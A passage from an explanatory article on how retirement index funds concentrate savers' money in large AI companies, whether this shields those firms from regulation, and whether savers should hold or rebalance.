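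Employers could add an equal-weight or foreign fund to their retirement plan's menu, or choose a target-date fund with more foreign shares. Few workers would choose the added fund, since most never leave the default.

### Do retirement savings protect AI companies from regulation?

Lee, a doctoral researcher in sociology, argues that these defaults have made it politically hard to act against the AI companies. Breaking up Alphabet, or restricting the data that companies use to train AI, would immediately lower share prices and shrink tens of millions of retirement accounts. The benefits, such as more privacy and fewer job losses, would come later and be harder to see. Senators would not want to explain a 15 per cent fall in those accounts to voters. On this view, the companies are protected without lobbying because savers who never chose to own them have a stake in their share prices. Those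 savers include workers whose jobs AI threatens, who would end up defending the companies.

Lee therefore wants changes to retirement saving alongside any tougher regulation. The options include a larger state pension, indices that no single sector can dominate, clearer warnings about concentration, and default standards that take it into account.

A 15 per cent loss is too high an estimate for most savers. A young worker in a typical target-date fund has about 15 per cent of the money in the six large AI companies, and would lose that much only if their shares became worthless. If regulation cut the shares' value by a fifth, the worker would lose about 3 per cent, or $900 on a $30,000 balance. A worker earning $60,000 a year would gain more than $900 if the same regulation let them keep their job for one extra month. Breaking up a company also needn't destroy value, because its shareholders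 receive shares in each of the new companies.

Share ownership is also very unequal, which weakens the argument. The richest tenth of households own most of the shares, so most of the dollars at stake belong to a small part of the electorate. But most Americans own a few shares, and a voter may be angry about a small loss. The richest owners can also influence Congress in other ways, such as through donations. If AI companies do enjoy political protection, it seems likelier to come from wealthy shareholders than from a 30-year-old with a pension.

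Recent politics only partly supports Lee. The US government won its search monopoly case against Google in 2024, when Alphabet was already one of the largest holdings in American retirement plans. The government asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, but the judge refused in 2025. Democrats won Congress this November on promises of tougher AI rules, but people voted before the worst of the sell-off, and nobody knows how many of those promises Democrats would keep if share prices fell for a long time.

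### The case for doing nothing

Most savers who own a cheap index fund and won't need the money for decades have good reasons to keep it. The fund costs them about $30 to $50 a year for every $100,000 invested, and it will own whichever companies replace today's market leaders, as it did through the earlier changes that Vanguard traced.

Most people who try to beat the market trail it. About nine in ten professional managers who pick large American shares trail the S&P 500 over 15 years. Morningstar has estimated that ordinary investors earn about one percentage point a year less than the funds they own, because they tend to buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

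This autumn, someone who sold an S&P 500 fund at the low close on 20 November and bought back on 1 December, when the market looked calmer, paid 7 per cent more for the same shares. Selling on 6 October would have been well timed, but the index had just set a record and few people had a reason to sell that day.

Doing nothing is a poor plan for someone who holds too many shares and will need the money soon. In The Conversation's *How to protect your retirement savings if the AI boom fizzles*, Pawan Jain, a finance professor at Texas A&M University, recommends that savers keep enough in savings and low-risk funds to cover the years when they will need the money. The retired couple in the earlier example have half their savings outside shares, which would cover about twelve years of withdrawals before they had to sell any shares.
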